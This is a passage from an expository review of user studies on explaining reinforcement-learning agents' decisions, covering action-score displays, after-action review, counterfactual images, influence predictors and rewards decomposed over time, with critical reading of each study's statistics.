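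The comparison is fragile because both perfect rankings came from the fast group, whose other two members placed only two and three agents correctly. Randomly dividing these nine people into groups of four and five would give the group of four an average of 4.25 or more correct placements about 7% of the time. People also chose their own pace, and those who worked quickly may have been better at the task for other reasons.

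The fast group gave little sign of using the scores. Only one of the four wrote an interpretation of a chart, and they often wrote "Nothing" or left the answer blank when asked on the form what in the explanation had helped. Dodge and colleagues note that these people had moved the mouse over the charts and seemed to look at them, so they may have used the charts more than their answers suggest.

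The scores may have helped one of the two participants who ranked the agents perfectly. This participant drew a small diagram of each agent's wins and losses and used the diagrams to decide which further games to watch. But for agents 3 and 4, the hardest pair, the participant said that agent 3's decision-making "in the graphs" had made a lot of sense. The participant ranked this pair correctly, though a guess would be right half the time.

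### A ranking test with a group that saw no scores

In his dissertation, Dodge reports a later experiment that did include a group without displays. He divided 87 people among the same eight combinations of layouts that Koujalgi and colleagues used, about 11 per combination. Each person ranked four agents. The program fixed the time for each game, so nobody could gain an advantage by watching more games.

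| Layouts shown | Average ranking loss (lower is better) | How much people liked it (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Through-Time + On-the-Board | 3.60 | 5.20 |
| On-the-Board + Best-to-Worst | 3.80 | 4.44 |
| None | 3.82 | 2.91 |
| Through-Time | 4.36 | 5.08 |
| Through-Time + Best-to-Worst | 4.40 | 5.56 |
| All three | 4.55 | 4.82 |
| Best-to-Worst | 4.60 | 4.00 |
| On-the-Board | 4.73 | 3.91 |

The group without scores came third out of eight. Its average loss was 3.82, compared with an average of 4.29 over the seven groups with scores.

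The task was hard because Dodge chose agents that were close in strength. Random rankings of four agents have an average loss of 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. If people's losses varied by a similar amount, the average for a group of 11 has a standard error of about 0.6, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.9. The best group beat the group without scores by only 0.22. Dodge reports no significance tests, and these differences look like what chance would produce if the displays had no effect. Taken together, though, the 87 people did better than guessing.

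Dodge suggests that pairs of layouts worked best because each layout helped people answer different questions. Two of the three pairs came first and second, but the third pair, which people liked most, came fifth.

People clearly disliked having no scores, although they ranked the agents about as well without them. Whether people like a display is therefore a poor guide to whether it works. Towers and colleagues found similar results when they asked people to identify the goals of Ms. Pacman agents. How often people were right did not correlate with how easy they found an explanation to use or how well they thought they understood it.

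The experiment also measures explanation resolution only indirectly. Ranking loss depends on which agents the researchers picked, so the same display would get a better result with agents that differed more. To find the smallest difference people can detect, researchers would have to vary the gap between two agents in small steps and see when people start to do better than guessing. Mutants would make this easy because researchers can add any amount of noise to them.

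### A fixed series of questions

People who look at an explanation, in the laboratory or in real use, have to decide what to check and in what order. In a summary of their research, Dodge and colleagues write that participants were using up effort on inventing a procedure as well as on understanding the agent, so the researchers decided to give them one.

They took it from the US Army, which introduced the *after-action review* in the mid-1970s as a way for soldiers to discuss a training exercise once it was over. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for one person who is assessing an agent:

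1. A facilitator explains the rules of the task.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. Before a decision, the person writes down what should happen.
4. The person watches the decision and describes what happened.
5. The person suggests why it happened, then sees the agent's explanation.
6. The person says what the agent should have done differently.
7. After the last decision, the person sums up what they have learned about the agent.

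Reviewers repeat steps 3 to 6 for every decision under review. Asking for a prediction first makes it harder for people to just accept whatever the agent does. Participants in the ten-person ranking study answered a version of these questions after every game, so their results reflect the questions as well as the charts.

Dodge, Khanna and colleagues first tried the process with 11 students who knew strategy games. Only one said it didn't help, and several said it kept their thinking organised. The students mostly listed possibilities when asked what should happen, and mostly described how to get a better result when asked what they would change. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the process improved their understanding of the agent.

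### Scores alone against a search tree

These studies used Tug of War, the two-lane game from Dodge's tree display. The researchers built it in StarCraft II. Each player defends one base in each lane and buys buildings that produce troops. There are three types of troops, and each type beats one of the others and loses to the third. The troops fight without further orders. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

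The explanation was the tree display, which shows the agent's search two rounds ahead and gives a predicted chance of winning for each action.

In their second study, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues compared this tree with a display much closer to an all-action score display. It kept only the tree's first row, which showed the agent's top five actions and their values, and let people add more actions. Two groups of 11 people, one for each display, watched the same agent make the same choices and went through the same review questions.

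| | Action values only | Full search tree |
|---|---|---|
| People who made at least one remark based on the explanation | 5 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Remarks that described the explanation | 7 | 23 |
| Remarks that drew a conclusion from it | 9 | 16 |
| Reports of a fault | 4 | 9 |

With groups this small, a difference as large as the one in the first row would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The content of the fault reports is more informative than their number. All four reports from people with action values objected to the agent's strategy, such as "Why didn't AI use all remaining resources?" A spectator could have made that complaint without seeing any explanation. People with the tree also checked individual predictions against the game. One noticed that the agent had expected the wrong troops and wrote, "Prediction of marines was wrong."

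A list of action values gives people less to check than a prediction about the game does. If the agent puts its chance of winning at 70% and then loses, the estimate may still have been right. But when it predicts that the enemy will have four marines next round, people can see within seconds whether it was correct.

The tree also had drawbacks. Among the people who filled in a workload questionnaire, those with the tree reported more frustration (a median of 9 against 3), though they reported less mental demand (11 against 14.5). In the first study, which used paper drawings of the tree, some people became certain of the agent's long-term plan, although the agent looked only two rounds ahead. In the second study, 10 of the 21 people whose screen recordings survived only zoomed and moved around the display, so they saw only what the designer had chosen to show at the start.

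### Finding ten known faults

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the review process in a controlled experiment. They recruited 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and had taken no AI classes. They assigned them by coin flip, 33 to work with the review process and 32 without it. Everybody saw the same search tree, which showed five of the 20 actions the agent had searched: the best two, the middle one and the worst two.

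Participants looked for errors in the agent's reasoning at two decisions, each with five known faults. Half of the ten faults were wrong predictions about the battlefield. In one, the agent predicted that a building would produce two new troops when it could produce only one. The other five mostly concerned the predicted result of the game. For example, the agent estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% after buying one marine and 0.1% after buying two. The agent had made all these kinds of error on its own, but the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten because people in pilot sessions had rarely noticed them.

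Participants earned up to one point for marking the right place and up to one for describing the fault. *Recall* is the share of the available points a person earned. *Precision* is the points earned relative to the number of problems the person reported, so it falls if someone reports problems indiscriminately.

| | With the review process | Without it | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
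| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 | not reported |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% | 1.12 |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% | 0.51 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, so the gain in recall is very large. The gain in precision is moderate and only just significant (p = 0.046). People with the review process did better on every one of the ten faults. Khanna and colleagues say these people were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the probabilities. Their recall was about three times that of people without the process.

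Even the better group missed more than three-quarters of the points. The low precision is less worrying than it looks. The researchers told people that anything they thought was a problem counted as one, but gave credit only for the ten faults on the list, so some of the uncredited reports may have described real weaknesses.

The experiment is good evidence that the whole package worked, but the package had several parts. For each problem, people in the review group answered questions about what, why and what to change. They could label each problem, and they had to finish one row of the tree before moving to the next. They also spent significantly more time on both decisions. Making people search row by row, or look for longer, might produce much of the benefit without the questions.

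Both groups had the same explanation, so comparing them also can't show whether it helped. Some of the faults would be visible in a plain display of scores, for example when 99% and 0.1% appear next to two nearly identical purchases. Recall for wrong predictions about the result was 20.8% with the process and 7.5% without it, so people often missed such contradictions even when both numbers were on the screen.

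### A test that would isolate the scores

None of these experiments compared how well people find faults with and without the scores. Hamid and colleagues' study of 69 people didn't either, because both groups had the full charts.

A suitable experiment would need at least three groups: one that sees no scores, one that sees only the chosen action's score, and one that sees the scores of all actions. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether any benefit came from seeing the rejected actions' scores. All groups should watch the same games for the same length of time and answer the same review questions. The games should stop before anyone wins, so that people can't judge the agents by their results.

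The choice of faults matters just as much. Researchers could train an agent on games in which diagonal lines don't count, giving it a systematic blind spot they could describe exactly. They should include each kind of fault that scores can reveal: a wrong score, a right score that the agent doesn't act on, and a near tie settled by chance. They should also include decisions with no fault, to count false alarms.

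Marking the answers fairly is harder. If people earn points for pointing at a wrong number, the group without numbers can't earn any, so the group with the display will get higher marks even if it understands the agent no better. It would be fairer to show everyone new positions without scores and ask where the agent is likely to go wrong. Someone who knows that the agent ignores diagonals can answer this whether they learned it from the charts or the board. Gyevnar and Towers call for standard benchmarks in this field, and a published set of agents with known faults would let other researchers test their own displays on the same task.

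The groups would also have to be larger than most of those described here. A comparison needs about 64 people in each group, or 192 for all three, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the gain in precision that Khanna and colleagues found.

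## What do the scores leave unexplained about the agent's expectations and goals?

Even someone who reads every score correctly may not know what an agent is trying to do. Suppose two warehouse robots reach the same junction, and both score left at 6 and right at 4. (The example is invented.)

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | 10 points for delivering a parcel | 1 point for each piece of litter |
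| What it expects on the left | A 60% chance of a delivery | Six pieces of litter |
| What it expects on the right | A 40% chance of a delivery | Four pieces of litter |
| What its scores depend on | Which doors are open | Where the litter is |

Both robots turn left, and a display of the scores for all possible actions would look the same for each. But if someone shuts the door at the far end of the left corridor, A will turn right and B will still turn left. If someone sweeps the left corridor instead, B will turn right and A will still turn left.

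For each robot, the scores don't show what would have happened if it had turned right, what in the building produced the 6, what change would have reversed its choice, or what its overall goal is.

A program can't reliably work out the answers from the scores either. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove this with an agent that moves up or down twice. It earns the most, 2 points, by moving in the same direction both times. Its best score at the start is therefore 2, which doesn't show whether it expects to finish at the top or the bottom. To find out, a designer has to record the expected events while the agent is learning, or run the trained agent forward and watch.

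### Playing out the rejected action

COViz, a tool by Amitai and colleagues, produced the videos of second-choice actions that helped people most when combined with reward bars. The program forces the second choice and plays out what follows, then returns to a saved state and lets the agent continue with its first choice, so both futures start from the same moment. It overlays the two futures in one video, in which a red rectangle starts on top of the agent's green car and moves away as the futures diverge.

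For the warehouse robots, such a video could show A heading for a door and B stopping to collect litter.

Someone still has to choose which moments to show. Amitai and colleagues first chose the decisions with the largest differences between scores, but the two futures in those videos were almost identical. The agents had such a strong incentive to undo the forced action that they went straight back to their original path. A large score difference therefore doesn't guarantee that a viewer will see different futures. The researchers instead chose the moments with the largest gap between the agent's estimated values of the two states where the futures ended.

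The design changes only one action, so it can't show what would happen if the agent followed a different plan over time. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a series of actions instead. *TalkToAgent* similarly criticises methods that intervene at a single step, and adds comparisons with different behaviours and whole policies.

Seeing more of an agent's possible futures doesn't always help people understand it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) shows people how an agent acts in situations it would not normally reach. People who saw these trajectories identified the agent's behaviour 36.38% of the time, which was better than people who saw random or critical states but barely better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. The method made no significant difference on a second task, evaluating policies.

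### Which rewards influenced the choice

A video shows what happens on each route, but the viewer has to work out which part of it mattered to the agent. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, try to state this in a sentence. They train extra models, called influence predictors, alongside the agent, with one for each source of reward. A robot might have one for its goal and another for a staircase it could fall down. Each predictor learns from the agent's experience but receives only its own kind of reward:

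$$U_c(s,a)=|r^{c}|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s',a')$$

Here U_c is the influence of reward source c. The vertical bars turn penalties into positive numbers, so U_c measures how strong the influence is, but not whether it is good or bad.

When a user asks why the agent didn't go up, the program simulates the agent's own route and the route it would take after going up. It averages each predictor over each route, drops any influence that is about equal on the two, and describes the rest in a sentence. One such explanation is that going down would lead through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer".

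Unlike the parts in reward decomposition, the influences don't have to add up to the agent's score. Because the formula takes a maximum, each predictor works as if the agent will head for that predictor's source of reward, even if the source is a danger. A high influence from the staircase therefore means that the stairs are close, not that the robot is likely to fall.

### Average scores against a sentence

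Alabdulkarim and colleagues compared these sentences with other explanations, including the agent's own values. They recruited 81 people online and showed each three mazes in which an agent had to reach a green square. Some coloured shapes in the mazes were dangerous, but the participants didn't know which. Each participant predicted whether the agent would go up or down, saw the answer, and then saw their group's explanation.

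Whichever route a participant chose for the first prediction, the program made an object on it dangerous, so that everyone began with a wrong answer to learn from. Only the second and third predictions counted.

| Explanation | Second maze correct | Third maze correct | Both correct | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about influences | 90.48% | 95.24% | 85.71% | 80.95% |
| Average values of the two paths | 80.95% | 80.95% | 66.67% | 47.62% |
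| Heatmap of values across the maze | 78.95% | 78.95% | 63.16% | 31.58% |
| None | 75.00% | 70.00% | 55.00% | not applicable |

The group in the second row saw only two averages, such as 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. They did somewhat better than people with no explanation and worse than people with the sentences, but only the difference between those other two groups was statistically significant. The percentages imply that 18 of 21 people got both answers right with the sentences and 14 of 21 with the averages. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time.

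When people wrote about their predictions, 71% of those who saw the sentences used the kinds of information the sentences contained. Those who saw the averages most often referred to the position of the goal, and only 28% of them mentioned rewards. The averages showed that the agent preferred to go up, which people had just watched it do, but not that the blue squares were dangerous. The averages were also hard to interpret because the agent could get at most 1 point in an episode, so values near 10 can't have been in the task's own points.

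However, the test suited the sentences well, because they named the dangerous object and the later predictions depended on knowing which object that was. The averages also summarised two whole paths, not the actions available at a single decision. The experiment is therefore some evidence that people learn little from a bare comparison of values, but it did not directly test displays of the scores of all possible actions.

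### What change would reverse the choice

A *counterfactual state* is a slightly different situation in which the agent would have acted differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Pacman agent that doesn't take the shortest route to a pill, perhaps because it is avoiding a ghost or because it hasn't recognised the route. In the counterfactual image, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the shortest route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

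Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, produce such images for Atari games with several extra networks:

1. An encoder compresses the game image into 16 numbers. Its training pushes it to leave out anything that reveals which action the agent would take.
2. A generator learns to redraw the image from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities, so the probabilities have to supply the missing details.
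3. To explain a decision, the program changes the agent's internal representation of the image as little as it can until the agent favours another action. This gives a new set of probabilities.
4. The generator redraws the image with the new probabilities, and coloured highlights mark what has changed.

The researchers tested the images with two Space Invaders agents, one of which couldn't see its own ship. The two earned almost the same points on average, so the fault couldn't be detected from their results alone. After watching a video of each agent, 17 of 30 people identified the faulty one. After studying the generated images, 27 of them did, and 60% could say what the agent couldn't see, which none of them had managed before. The fault was visible because the ship never moved in the images made for the faulty agent.

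Another 30 people went through the same steps with real game images, chosen as the closest match from 25 million frames in which the agent acted differently. The number who succeeded fell from 19 to 14, which may have been chance. The first group's improvement therefore didn't come from having a second try alone.

Yet most of the generated images probably didn't change the agent's action as intended. When Huber and colleagues fed images from Olson and colleagues' method back into the agents, only 17% to 28% led to the intended action. People could still find the blind agent, because they only had to notice which object never changed. To learn why an agent made a particular choice, they would need images that changed that choice.

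Huber and colleagues' own method treats the problem as image translation, like turning a picture of a horse into one of a zebra, and changed the agent's action as intended in 46% to 70% of cases. In their user study, people tried to identify which object mattered most to each of three Pacman agents. They averaged 0.8 correct answers out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new one. The images didn't help people choose the right agent for a given aim, such as surviving longest, or make them more satisfied.

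The gain in understanding is probably somewhat overstated. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group, then excluded some, including those who never looked at the counterfactuals. This left all 30 in the group without counterfactuals but only 23 in the group with the new method, and those 23 may have been more attentive.

Searching for real situations avoids the problem of impossible images but takes longer. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared four methods on an agent that moves bicycles between five docking stations:

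| | Generated situation | Situation found by tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible (no station holds more bikes than it has room for, for example) | 82% | 100% |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% |
| Time per explanation | Under a millisecond, after about 16 hours of training | 191 seconds |

The other two methods, which also searched for reachable situations, took 35 and 71 seconds and changed more than half of the features. The state has 38 features, so even the best method changed about 12 of them on average. A user who sees 12 differences at once can't tell which one reversed the choice. Gajcin and colleagues didn't test the explanations on users.

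### When the agent expects its rewards

Designers can also look for the agent's aims in the rewards it expects. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split each action's score by time. Their example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, it expects these discounted rewards:

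| | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes are worth 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers going down only because the rewards come sooner. The Q-values alone would not show this. They also would not show that if the battery failed just before the last step, the drone would have earned three coins by going down and nothing by going up.

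To produce such a table, the network needs N + 1 outputs for each action instead of one. The first N estimate the reward at each of the next N steps, and the last covers everything after that:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{i}r_{t+i}\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}r_{t+i}\right]$$

Training moves the first output towards the reward the agent has just received, the second towards the discounted first output at the following state, and so on. The agent adds up the outputs for each action and chooses by the total, as an ordinary agent would.

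Nobody can recover this list from a finished agent's Q-values, so Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents. Retraining took about seven hours on one graphics processor, and the new agents played about as well as the old ones. In the game Seaquest, they compared the rewards one agent expected from firing and from waiting. The agent expected a reward sooner if it fired and slightly later if it waited, and after that the two predictions were the same. The margin between the two actions' scores would have shown that the agent preferred to fire, but not that it expected waiting only to delay the reward.

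### Can people tell which goal an agent is pursuing?

The 2025 goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues compared a chart of this kind with three other types of explanation. Each of the four Ms. Pacman agents in the study had learned a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life. The 100 participants each answered four questions with each type of explanation.

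| Explanation of one decision | Correct goal | Correct when "very confident" | Ease of identifying the goal (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.23 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 2.61 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 2.72 |
| Guessing | 25% | | |

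Only the video gave results clearly above chance for every goal, and even then accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. With saliency maps, the most common answer for each of the four agents was a wrong goal.

People found the sentence about the next action almost as easy to use as the video, but they were right about half as often with it. They rated the reward chart hardest to use, although their accuracy with it was second best. People who were more confident after watching the video were more often right, but those who were very confident after reading about the next action did worse than guessing.

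None of the four explanations showed the scores of all possible actions, so the study is only indirect evidence about such displays. Scores would probably have revealed which agent was trying to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. The other three would have been much harder to tell apart. As with the two warehouse robots, the same score could reflect different goals: ignoring discounting, a score of 5 could mean five dots, five pills and ghosts, or ten steps of survival at half a point each.

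### What the added models can get wrong

A defender of score displays can reply that the scores come from the agent's own computation, while these designs add models and simulations that may be wrong. If an agent always takes its highest-scored action, the scores determine its choice, so even a badly mistaken score shows what the agent acted on. A fluent sentence about danger may describe something that did not affect the decision.

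The influence predictors are open to this objection. Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined them to predict the maze agent's actions, and the predictions were right 72% of the time, or 76% with a classifier trained for the purpose. They were more accurate where influences were strong. The predictors may have disagreed with the agent partly because they used a discount factor of 0.5 and the agent used 0.99. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value in the agent's calculation and 0.1% in a predictor's. In a more complex game, Crafter, the combined predictors came within about 3% of the agent's values on average. But a close total doesn't prove that each predictor is right, because their errors can cancel out.

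Simulated futures use the real agent, but they show what it does rather than what it expected. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experience. The agent overestimated the risk of going bust if it took another card, so it stopped too early. A simulation that forced it to take a card would show the true risk but would not explain the agent's caution.

Their remedy is a *belief map*, which the agent learns alongside its scores using a matching update rule. For each action, the map records how often the agent expects to take each possible action in each later situation, giving less weight to later visits. Multiplying these expected visits by their rewards and adding the results should give the action's Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that this holds after every training step if the agent stores the map and the Q-values in tables that start at zero. The proof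 doesn't cover neural networks, but a designer can still check the map by seeing how far the sum is from the Q-value.

Splitting rewards by time has a similar safeguard, because the agent chooses actions by the sum of the parts. But the chart describes the retrained agent, and the original agent may have had different expectations. The designer can check generated images by running the agent on each one and discarding those that don't change its action.

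In a simple task, designers can sometimes do without the extra models. On a 9-4-4 board, they could let a user remove one of the opponent's pieces and have the network rescore every square. Using only the agent's own computation, this would show how the piece affected each score. But some edited boards could never occur in a real game, and the network's scores for those may be unreliable.
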